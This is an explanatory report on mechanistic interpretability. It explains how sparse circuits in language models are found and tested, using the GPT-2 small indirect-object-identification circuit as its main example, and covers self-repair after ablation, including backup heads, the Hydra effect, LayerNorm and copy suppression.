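# Why sparse circuit explanations of language models often fail under confound controls and ablation tests

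## How a sparse circuit is found and tested

A circuit is a small set of a neural network's parts that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which studies the inside of a trained network to work out how it computes its answers. Developers set up a language model's training but do not write the procedure it learns, so nobody knows beforehand which parts copy a name or match a verb to its subject. A circuit explanation names the parts behind one behaviour and the connections between them, and leaves out the rest of the network. It is called sparse because it names only a few parts.

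*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether the circuit is both enough to produce the behaviour and needed for it. Such a failure can be evidence against the circuit or against the test, and telling which requires some knowledge of how researchers find circuits.

### The model as a graph

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers containing attention heads and MLP blocks. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, while MLP blocks, which are small networks of artificial neurons, transform the information at a single position. At the end, the model computes a logit, or raw score, for every token in its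 vocabulary, and the tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next.

These parts communicate through a running sum, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each attention head or MLP block reads the current sum, computes something from it and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream is only the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and each adds its own term. A head's output stays in the sum unless a later part cancels it.

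The input to each part of the model is a sum with one term for each earlier part, so a researcher can draw the model as a graph. The nodes are components, the units a researcher can intervene on. These may be attention heads and MLP blocks, or finer units such as single neurons or learned features (patterns of activity that a separate algorithm has picked out). An edge runs from one component to a later one whose input includes the first one's output. A circuit is a subgraph, a selection of components or edges.

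The choice between components and edges affects the experiments because changing a component's output affects everything downstream, whereas changing one edge directly affects only a single receiver. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, therefore recommend testing a circuit at the same level at which it was defined. If the claim concerns particular edges but the test keeps every outgoing edge of the components involved, the test includes connections that the search did not select.

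### From a task to a circuit

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes circuit discovery as a fairly standard sequence that begins with a task the model can do and a set of prompts that call for it. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a model should continue "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

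The researcher also needs a measure of how well the model is doing. A common choice is the logit difference, or margin, which is the score for the right answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one, such as "Rome" minus "Paris". A component that raises the scores of all city names equally does not change the margin. The margin is also roughly additive, like the residual stream, while probabilities are not. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. However, the margin rises when the wrong answer's score falls as well as when the right answer's score rises, so an intervention that merely damages the model can look like an improvement.

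Next comes a partner for each prompt, altered in some chosen respect. "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps the rest of the sentence. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations, the values that each component outputs. A further run repeats one of the prompts, but with a selected component's activation overwritten by the saved value from the other. This is patching, and it works in two directions:

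- Noising writes activations from the altered prompt into a run on the original prompt. If the margin falls, the behaviour depended on the component in that run.
- Denoising writes activations from the original prompt into a run on the altered one. If the margin recovers, the component was enough to restore the behaviour.

Exact patching requires a separate run for every component and every prompt, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. Many methods instead use gradients to estimate the effect of each patch. They multiply the slope of the margin with respect to each activation by the difference between the two saved values. A single backward pass gives the slopes for all components. The estimate assumes that the margin changes linearly with the activation, so it is inaccurate where the response is curved. Other methods remove edges one after another and keep only those whose removal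 noticeably changes the output. Still others train an adjustable switch for each edge, to turn off as many edges as possible while keeping the output close to the original.

Whatever the scoring method, the researcher keeps the highest-scoring components or edges, up to some size or threshold, and tests the resulting circuit. In the more detailed studies, researchers spend a long time between these two steps guessing what each component does and designing experiments to check their guesses. Sharkey and colleagues note that papers rarely show this repeated guessing and checking, only the description that survived it. They also note that researchers have picked tasks that are simple to define and study, so the method is probably harder to apply elsewhere than published results suggest.

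### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Both the search and the tests rely on ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with another value to remove the information in it.

Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zeros. This removes everything the component contributes, including anything it contributes equally on every prompt. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how a small model picks the right name to end a sentence (the indirect object identification task), Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) object that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on the average activation as a fixed offset, which zeroing also removes.

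Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so the choice of prompts can affect the result. Resample ablation, which is the same operation as noising, uses the activation from one other prompt instead. It replaces only the information that differs between the two prompts. Both methods keep the model closer to its usual range of activity than zeroing does.

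An invented example with numbers shows how much can depend on this. Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", and let the margin be the score for "Rome" minus the score for the word "the". Two components contribute. Component D raises city names over other words and adds 3 on every prompt of this form. Component E responds to the landmark: it adds 2 when the landmark is the Colosseum and 0 when it is somewhere outside Rome. The intact margin is 5. Ablating one component at a time gives these margins:

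| Component ablated | Zero | Resample from "The Louvre is in" | Mean over landmarks outside Rome | Mean over Colosseum prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (constant 3) | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| E (landmark) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Under zero ablation, D looks like the most important component because zeroing it removes 60 per cent of the margin. Resampling D has no effect, because D outputs 3 on the Louvre prompt too. The last column shows how mean ablation can also mislead. E contributes the same amount on every Colosseum prompt, so replacing its contribution with the average over those prompts alone changes nothing. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names to avoid this problem.

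Miller and colleagues found the same structure in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One edge carried only the positions of the tokens, and it belonged to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation tests for everything involved in answering "Rome", including whatever determines that a city name is due. With resampling, the need for a city name is already given, so the test is for what selects the city. Either test can be reasonable, but it would be a mistake for a paper to report D as the place where the model stores the location of the Colosseum based on the zero column.

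### What the tests measure

A common notation makes the usual test criteria easiest to compare. Let M be the full model and C the circuit, and let F(X) be the average margin when the components in X run normally and everything else is ablated. F(∅) is the average margin with every candidate component ablated, and M∖C is the model without the circuit.

**Faithfulness** is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues measure it as the gap |F(M) − F(C)|. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, subtract a baseline, F(∅), and use the ratio (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)), which is 1 when the circuit recovers the full margin. In the Colosseum example, keeping D and resampling E leaves a margin of 3 out of 5, or 60 per cent of the full margin. But resampling both components also leaves 3, so D's score is 0 once the baseline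 is subtracted.

A **necessity** test reverses the experiment by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compute (F(M) − F(M∖C)) / (F(M) − F(∅)), which equals 1 when ablating the circuit hurts performance as much as ablating every candidate component.

**Completeness**, as Wang and colleagues define it, requires the circuit and the full model to behave similarly when the same circuit components are removed from both. For every subset K of the circuit, the difference |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. If it is large for some K, something outside the circuit also contributes to the behavior.

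**Minimality** means that the circuit has no unnecessary components. Each component should affect the circuit's performance when at least one set of the other components is removed.

**Specificity**, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues define it, is a circuit's necessity score on its own task minus the average harm that the same ablation does to other tasks. They cap the necessity score at 1 and count any improvement on another task as zero harm. If ablating a circuit removes 0.9 of the behaviour on its own task and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 of the behaviour on three others, the average harm is 0.3 and specificity is 0.6.

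Papers do not use the same terms for these criteria. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, follow several earlier papers in using "completeness" for what this report calls necessity. *MechRL* (2026), a paper on finding circuits by reinforcement learning, uses "specificity" to mean that a random subgraph of the same size fails where the circuit succeeds. Two papers can therefore report that a circuit passed the same criterion when they ran quite different experiments.

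### Why passing one test does not settle the others

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference between faithfulness and completeness with a model in which either of two paths is enough to produce the output. For example, suppose paths A and B each send a signal of 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, and the margin is 4 if at least one signal arrives and 0 otherwise. The step that combines the signals counts as part of the output and cannot be ablated.

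The intact model has a margin of 4, and the margin stays at 4 when only path A or only path B is kept. Each path therefore has a faithfulness of 1, and a researcher who found either one could report success. Removing either path alone from the full model also leaves the margin at 4, so each has a necessity of 0, but removing both reduces the margin to 0. The completeness test shows that the circuit {A} is incomplete when K is A. Removing A leaves a margin of 0 in the circuit and 4 in the full model, which is the largest possible difference.

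Some search methods also miss one or both paths. Noising one path at a time gives each a score of zero, so neither is selected. A gradient estimate also gives both a score of zero if the response has levelled off when both signals are present. A method that removes edges one at a time discards the first path it reaches without lowering the margin, then has to keep the other, so the search order determines which circuit the paper reports. Denoising finds both, because restoring either one raises the margin from 0 to 4.

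Denoising fails in the opposite arrangement, where the margin is 4 only if both A and B send their signal. Each is necessary, because removing either one destroys the behaviour, but neither is faithful alone, because keeping only one gives a margin of 0. Chen and colleagues treat the earlier arrangement as an OR gate and this one as an AND gate. They show that the smallest faithful circuit includes every input to an AND gate but only one input to each OR gate, while the smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour includes every input to an OR gate but only one input to each AND gate. A search for the fewest edges will therefore find different circuits depending on which criterion it optimises.

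A circuit can pass both tests and still leave out a relevant component. Suppose the behaviour needs B together with either A or a third component, G. The circuit {A, B} gives the full margin of 4 by itself, and ablating it leaves 0 because B is gone. But removing only A reduces the circuit's margin to 0, while the full model's margin stays at 4 because it still has G.

A full test of completeness would also cover faithfulness and necessity, since K may be the empty set or the whole circuit. Such a test is rarely possible. A circuit of 20 components has more than a million subsets, so researchers test a sample, and passing on the sample does not guarantee passing on the rest. Completeness also does not imply minimality or specificity. The entire network is perfectly faithful, necessary and complete with respect to itself, but it is worthless as an explanation. Specificity is likewise independent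 of the other criteria. A component that every task depends on may have a necessity score of 1 for the task under study and 1 for all the others, which makes its specificity 0. In the AND arrangement, A could be highly specific because no other task uses it, yet produce nothing alone.

Several parts of a model may each be able to support the same behaviour, but this redundancy may not be visible while the model is intact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues borrow an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so her throw made no difference by the test of removal. Similarly, language models have components that do little until another component is ablated and then take over part of its work, an effect known as self-repair. Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose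 holding the possible backups at their values from the undisturbed run while ablating the main component. In the example, this means that Billy's rock still misses, so the bottle survives when Suzy does not throw.

### Where confounds enter

A confound is something other than the proposed mechanism that could produce the same experimental result. In circuit research, the prompts, the comparison group or the intervention can introduce one.

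Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that distinguish the two people, but misses those that detect that the sentence is about a political leader or that the answer is a country. Patching can also pick out irrelevant components when the prompts differ in more ways than the researcher intended. If the altered prompt is less grammatical or repeats a word that the original does not, components that track grammar or repetition will score well even if the task involves neither.

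How informative a circuit's score is depends on the comparison group. If a circuit with 5 per cent of the edges recovers 80 per cent of the margin, the result is informative when random selections of the same size recover almost nothing, and much less so when they recover 70 per cent. *MechRL* uses a random subgraph as this kind of control. The control does not rule out a second circuit that performs equally well, and it cannot show whether the selected edges serve one task or many. Showing that requires a comparison with other tasks.

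Ablating everything outside a circuit can distort the test, because the remaining components receive inputs unlike those in normal operation and recompute their outputs from them. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this context distortion. A circuit can score well because it still works with the replaced signals, even where another circuit of the same size reproduces the model's behaviour better. Repeating the test with several kinds of ablation is a partial safeguard, and the online checklist *Criterion I5 — Confound Control* counts a result from only one kind as a partial pass. Agreement between the results is reassuring but does not show what information a component carries. Showing that requires a content-matched control, which preserves the component's general activity and changes only the information it is supposed to hold.

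### How a circuit claim can fail

"The circuit failed" can mean several things. It can mean that the circuit isn't **necessary**, because the model behaves the same without it. Path A in the two-path model fails in this way, although it can still produce the behaviour.

A faithful circuit may not be **unique**. The usual measure of how much two circuits coincide is edge overlap, the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. Two separate paths, A and B, have an overlap of 0. Even a necessary circuit may not be unique. Suppose either path is enough to produce the behaviour, but both reach the output only through a component R. One circuit consists of the edges from A to R and from R to the output, and the other consists of the edges from B to R and from R to the output. Both are faithful, and ablating either destroys the behaviour because it removes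 R's only edge to the output. But they share only one of three edges, so a paper would be wrong to call either one "the" circuit for the task.

The circuit may not be **specific** to the task. Removing it destroys the behaviour but also disrupts many others, as would removing any component the model needs to read a sentence. The components still contribute to the task, but the claim that they form a mechanism for that task in particular fails.

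The result may instead be **an effect of the test**, produced by the prompts, the comparison or the ablation. Component D is a clear example because it adds 3 to the margin but holds no information about the Colosseum.

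## The indirect object identification circuit and its backup heads

The field's standard example of a circuit comes from GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In 2022, Wang and colleagues described how 26 of these heads pick the right name to end a sentence. As far as they knew, nobody had explained a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output on that scale. While checking their description, they found that the model could do the task almost as well without the heads that seemed to matter most.

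### The task and a three-step procedure

A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary". John is the subject of the second clause and Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues generated prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random first names, places and objects. The two names could appear in either order.

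Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3 per cent of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to the indirect object being about 35 times as probable as the subject.

A simple procedure is enough to get the answer:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

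Wang and colleagues argue that the heads in their circuit implement this procedure.

### How the heads divide the work

An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position up to that point. It "attends" to the positions whose keys match the query, meaning that it reads most from them. Many heads in the IOI circuit change where other heads attend.

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, which changes a head's output only along selected routes and holds the other attention heads at their original values. They first looked for heads that directly change the margin, then for heads that influence those, and so on towards the early layers. The table lists the heads in the opposite order, from input to output.

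| Class | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token | 3 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal its position |
| Induction | 4 | The second "John" | Produce a similar signal by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | The last word | Pass on the signal, turning the name movers away from "John" |
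| Name mover | 3 | The last word | Attend to "Mary" and raise her name's score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | The last word | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | The last word | Contribute mainly when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues' paper lists 26 heads in total, but its abstract on the website of ICLR, the conference where it was published, gives 28.

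In the example, the previous token heads store information about "John" at the word "went". The duplicate token heads attend directly from the second "John" to the first, while the induction heads match the second "John" to the information stored at "went". Induction heads usually help a model continue a repeated sequence by predicting that whatever followed a token last time will follow it again, but here they help mark a name as repeated.

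At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads read this signal from the second "John" and add it to the residual stream, where it alters the name movers' queries. The name movers then attend more to "Mary" than to "John" and copy the name they attend to. The negative name movers counteract this, which makes the model's prediction less confident. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging avoids large losses in training when the prediction is wrong.

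Wang et al. had good evidence for several of the roles they assigned to heads in the circuit. To check that the name mover heads copy names, they calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

The test of the S-inhibition heads was more demanding. Their output carries two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and a weaker one for the name itself. Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from prompts where one or both signals pointed to the wrong person. Inverting the name signal reduced the margin from 3.55 to 1.77, inverting the position signal reduced it to −0.99, and inverting both reduced it to −3.16. With both inverted, the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". This test is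 close to a content-matched control, so it is better evidence of what the heads carry than a drop in performance after ablation would be.

### How much the circuit recovers

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every attention head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over their three-name sentences. They computed the averages separately for each template to keep the grammar constant. The circuit alone produced a margin of 3.10, which is 87 per cent of the full model's 3.56. Miller and colleagues later showed that this percentage can exceed 100 or fall below zero when the ablation method changes.

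The circuit's sparsity depends on whether one counts heads or combinations of head and position. It contains 18 per cent of the model's attention heads but 1.1 per cent of the combinations, because Wang and colleagues kept each head only at the positions where it has a role.

Neither figure includes the MLP blocks, because the test left all of them running. Ablating the first block reverses the sign of the margin. Ablating any other block alone has little effect, but ablating all the others together lowers the margin to −1.1. The 87 per cent is therefore the performance of 26 heads together with every MLP block in the model.

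### Removing the name movers together

Most classes in the circuit contain several heads with similar roles, so Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any. If only these heads could bring the name to the output, the model should have failed. To the researchers' surprise, the margin fell by only 5 per cent.

They then repeated the path patching on the damaged model. Some heads that had contributed only slightly to the right answer now contributed the most. The negative name movers suppressed the right name less than before, and one had begun to promote it. The recovery therefore came partly from heads that copied more and partly from heads that suppressed the answer less.

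Wang and colleagues selected eight heads that belonged to no other class and had a direct effect above 2 per cent after the ablation. They called these backup name movers and added them to the circuit, which brought it from 18 heads to 26. They admit that the cut-off was arbitrary, but report that the exact choice of backup heads has little effect on the circuit's behaviour.

The researchers selected all eight backup heads in the same way, but the heads behave less uniformly than their name suggests. Four closely resemble the name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two attend mainly to the subject, which is the wrong answer.

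Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so trains the model to work without them. Later work offers other explanations. For instance, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) find in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit already act as counterweights in the intact model.

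In the intact model, the name movers have the largest direct positive effect on the margin, and their attention and copying fit the role. The 5 per cent result shows that they are not necessary, but it does not show that they are inactive in normal operation.

### The completeness and minimality tests

The backup heads showed that a faithful circuit could still be missing something, so Wang and colleagues also tested theirs for completeness and minimality. In the notation of the previous section, completeness requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every K ⊆ C. Minimality requires that

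for every head v ∈ C there is a K ⊆ C∖{v} for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Ablating head 7.9 (head 9 in layer 7, counting from zero) reduces the circuit's margin from 0.92 to 0.24 when the other three S-inhibition heads have already been removed. The test uses the absolute value of the change because ablating a negative name mover raises the margin. Every head met the lenient standard of changing the margin by at least 1 per cent of the full model's margin, but two of the backup heads barely did so, with a change from 0.45 to 0.41.

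Completeness was harder to establish, since a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues used three methods to choose K, the subset of heads to remove. Two of these were drawing ten subsets at random and removing each class of heads as a whole. With both methods, the circuit and the model performed similarly, which suggested that the circuit was complete.

Their third method searched for disagreement. It started with no heads removed, drew ten random candidates from the circuit, and removed the one that did most to drive the circuit and the model apart. It then drew new candidates and repeated the step. This greedy search does not guarantee the worst subset, but it found much worse ones than the other methods had. The largest gap was 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original margin. (That this equals the share of the margin the circuit recovers is a coincidence.)

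One of the subsets it found consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Another combines a negative name mover, an induction head and both previous token heads. The same heads are removed from both the circuit and the model, so the gap between them must come from attention heads outside the circuit, or from the circuit's heads at positions it leaves out. Wang and colleagues could not say which, or what those heads contribute, because the subsets mix heads from different classes and had no obvious interpretation. They state that the circuit fails the most challenging tests.

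Judged by faithfulness alone, a simpler circuit is better than the 26-head one. This "naive" circuit had 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers and fewer duplicate token and induction heads. Its margin was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46. But its behavior diverged from the model's when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads, because the model still had its backup heads and the naive circuit did not. The extra heads therefore made the circuit more complete, although both circuits did about equally badly when a greedy search chose which heads to remove.

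### Why removing one head at a time was not enough

The effects of single ablations predict the effect of a joint ablation only if they add up, which they did not in the previous section's two-path model. The IOI circuit has the same problem on a larger scale. A backup head does little while the name movers are running, so ablating it alone makes it look unimportant. Ablating one name mover alone also understates what that head does, because the others can make up for some of the loss. Ablating all three name movers together showed that something was compensating, but the researchers had to search the damaged model again to identify the backup heads.

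The greedy result also depends on removing heads in combination. There are 26 ways to remove one head from the circuit and 65,780 ways to remove five. A circuit can match the model after every single-head removal and still differ from it after some larger ones. Here, testing ten random subsets also failed to reveal the problem.

Exhaustive testing is possible only for a small pool of heads. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads for this task. They patched the heads rather than removing them, copying their outputs at the last word from a second prompt and checking whether the model then preferred that prompt's answer. In GPT-2 small, a set of three heads could switch the answer more than 90 per cent of the time. No single head or pair among all 144 heads could do this, so here too, testing heads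 individually would have missed the combination.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes a similar effect of joint removal in other models. The study removed task information at two places, the repeated name and the end of the prompt. In five of the six models, removing it at either place alone left a score between 0.72 and 0.97, where 0.5 is chance, and removing it at both brought the score to 0.55 or below. In the sixth, GPT-2 small, removing it at the repeated name alone brought the score near chance. The backup name movers can replace other heads that copy a name, but they still need information about which name to copy.

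### Prompts on which the procedure should fail

If the model follows the three-step procedure, it should do worse when both names occur twice, because step 2 discards both and leaves no name to output. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The margin fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the error rate was only 0.4 per cent, so the added length does not explain the increase.

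This result supports the claim that the model uses repetition to rule out a name, but it also shows that this procedure does not fully explain the model's behaviour. A model that strictly followed the procedure would rule out both names, have to guess between them, and be right half the time. GPT-2 small still preferred the right name on about 77 per cent of these prompts.

Nainani and colleagues (2024) examined this discrepancy in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They tested the model and the circuit on prompt variants that break the procedure's assumptions, including variants that also repeat the indirect object. The circuit still worked where the procedure should have failed. When they traced the computation on the new prompts, they found the same heads in the same roles, with some additional input connections.

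They attribute the circuit's success to a mechanism they call S2 hacking, after the label S2 for the subject's second mention. Wang and colleagues' definition of the circuit helps explain this, because it includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at the second "John". When the circuit runs alone, these heads can mark John as repeated but cannot do the same for Mary, even if her name also occurs twice. The circuit therefore gets the right answer partly because its definition already singles out the subject's position. The full model can run the same heads at every position, so the circuit's success on these prompts is weaker evidence about the full model than it first appears.

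The reuse of the heads is better support for the original account, because it suggests that Wang and colleagues found parts with fairly stable roles, not just a set that happened to fit their 15 templates. The three-step procedure is less well supported, because it predicts a tie where both the circuit and the model usually favour the right name.

The same heads may also work differently from one prompt to another. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt by identifying the signals that make each head attend where it does. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into distinct clusters that depended strongly on the order of the names. The heads received systematically different signals in different clusters, so a single diagram averages over more than one way of finding the answer. This fits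 the earlier finding that S-inhibition heads rely more on the position of the first "John" than on the name itself.

### The circuit's standing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use the IOI task mainly to test their methods. It is one of four tasks in the circuit-finding part of *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes it as one of the most studied tasks in the field.

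This popularity is a problem when the researcher is an AI system. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what the heads in known circuits do. When they asked the model about the IOI circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. An agent that agrees with the published account has therefore not necessarily replicated it independently.

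Haklay and colleagues also ran a test that does not rely on the published descriptions. They swapped weights between pairs of heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed, assuming that heads with the same function should be nearly interchangeable. Swapping one name mover with another changed the predictions less than swapping it with heads from other classes. The published classes scored 0.21 on a measure of group cohesion, compared with −0.28 for random groups. The classes evidently reflect real similarities between the heads, although 0.21 is modest given a maximum score of 1.

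It is less clear how far the circuit generalises beyond this one trained model. He and colleagues repeated their patching test on five models with the same architecture but different random starting points. Two heads were enough to switch the answer in each, compared with three in GPT-2 small, although all six models were about 99 per cent accurate on the task. Even within GPT-2 small, the 26 heads may not be the only possible circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues this from alternative circuits for the task.

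Some overviews still treat the explanation as complete. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) states that researchers described "the full circuit" of 26 heads, which is more than Wang and colleagues claimed. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured what is missing by looking separately at the rare prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the circuit's answer matched the model's on 99.5 per cent of the prompts the model answers correctly but on only 15.2 per cent of those it gets wrong. On most of the model's other errors, the circuit gave the right name.

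Zhang and colleagues then searched for omitted heads that would make the circuit reproduce the model's errors. They added 63 combinations of head and position and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model gets wrong. The share of errors the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on the correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. In one of the cases they traced, the added heads changed the queries of the circuit's S-inhibition heads and name movers, and the name movers then copied the wrong name.

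## Self-repair after ablation

When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, other components compensated, an effect called self-repair. Researchers have since found it in larger models, on other tasks and on ordinary text. They disagree about whether other components change their behavior to replace the ablated component, or were already counteracting it and stop once it is removed.

### Measuring self-repair

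A component can affect the answer's logit directly, by adding to it, and indirectly, by changing what later components do. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can isolate one component's output and calculate its direct effect, which is the number of logits it adds to the answer. The total effect is the change in the answer's logit when the researcher ablates the component and lets later components respond.

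If nothing responds, the two effects are the same size. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the answer's logit, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head contributes 3 logits and ablation reduces its contribution to 0, so ΔDE is −3. If the answer's logit falls by only 1, self-repair is −1 − (−3) = 2, so the rest of the model has made up 2 of the 3 lost logits. If the logit falls by 4, self-repair is −1. Rushing and Nanda do not count that as repair, because later components do worse without the head.

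The same 2 logits of repair can come about in quite different ways:

| | Head | Other component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, intact model | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Backup, head ablated | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Opponent, intact model | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Opponent, head ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ablation lowers the answer's score by 1 logit in both cases. In the first, another component has begun to raise the score. In the second, a component that was lowering the score has stopped doing so, and nothing has replaced the head.

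### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts, such as one asking for the sport that Honus Wagner played, and measured the logit of the model's most likely next token. For each layer, they compared the direct effect with the total effect of resample ablation.

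Researchers expected ablating a layer to do more damage than the layer's direct effect suggested, since it could also disrupt later layers that used the missing output. For most prompts and layers, it did less. In their main example, they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, and the attention heads in layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer. Other attention layers barely changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

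Many late MLP blocks lower the score of the token the model is about to predict, and after an ablation they lowered it less. At the middle layers, where repair was strongest, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logits.

Attention contributed more to the response than the MLP blocks did when the ablated layer was early, but at layer 23 of 32 nearly all of the response came from the MLP blocks. The response was also most regular at layer 23, where a straight-line fit to the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variance in the response. The name "Hydra" fits only part of what McGrath and colleagues found, because compensation at this layer came mainly from components that reduced their opposition.

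### Single heads on ordinary text

An attention layer contains many heads, so ablating a whole layer is a drastic intervention. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head at a time and used general text instead of factual prompts. In their main experiment, they ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its training data. They also tested other models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For each head, they focused on the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

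Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and always irregular. For a single head, it could be negligible on one token and exceed the head's own contribution on another. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear mechanism, and they described two mechanisms that contribute to it.

The first is LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes the logits. A head that supports the answer often writes in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so ablating it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything that remains. For a head with no attention heads or MLP blocks after it,

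Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation. Take an answer with a logit of 10, a head that contributes 0.5 of it and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. That is 0.19 logits of self-repair, although no other head or neuron has responded.

The size of this effect depends on the kind of ablation. For a Pythia-160M head that Rushing and Nanda use as a clear example, the ratio was above 1 on 91 per cent of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99 per cent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation.

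They estimate that LayerNorm restores around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but this estimate is rough. The raw fractions were often extreme, so they capped each token's value between 0 and 100 per cent before averaging. In places they also describe the 30 per cent as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

The second mechanism is anti-erasure. Some neurons respond to an earlier component by partly cancelling its contribution. If a head adds x to the answer's logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Such a neuron is the opponent in the table above.

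A few neurons can account for much of this self-repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last MLP block, restored at least 10 per cent of an ablated head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. However, the neurons involved vary with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten that compensated most on more than 16 per cent of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in both directions, so the few large changes are only part of the response.

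### Copy suppression

Attention heads can also counteract a prediction. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues described copy suppression in head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. A copy suppression head attends to an earlier occurrence of the token the model is about to predict and lowers that token's score.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) explains why a head that suppresses the correct name contributes to self-repair. The head uses the name movers' output to find that name. Without this output, it attends about equally to both names, so ablating the name movers also weakens the suppression.

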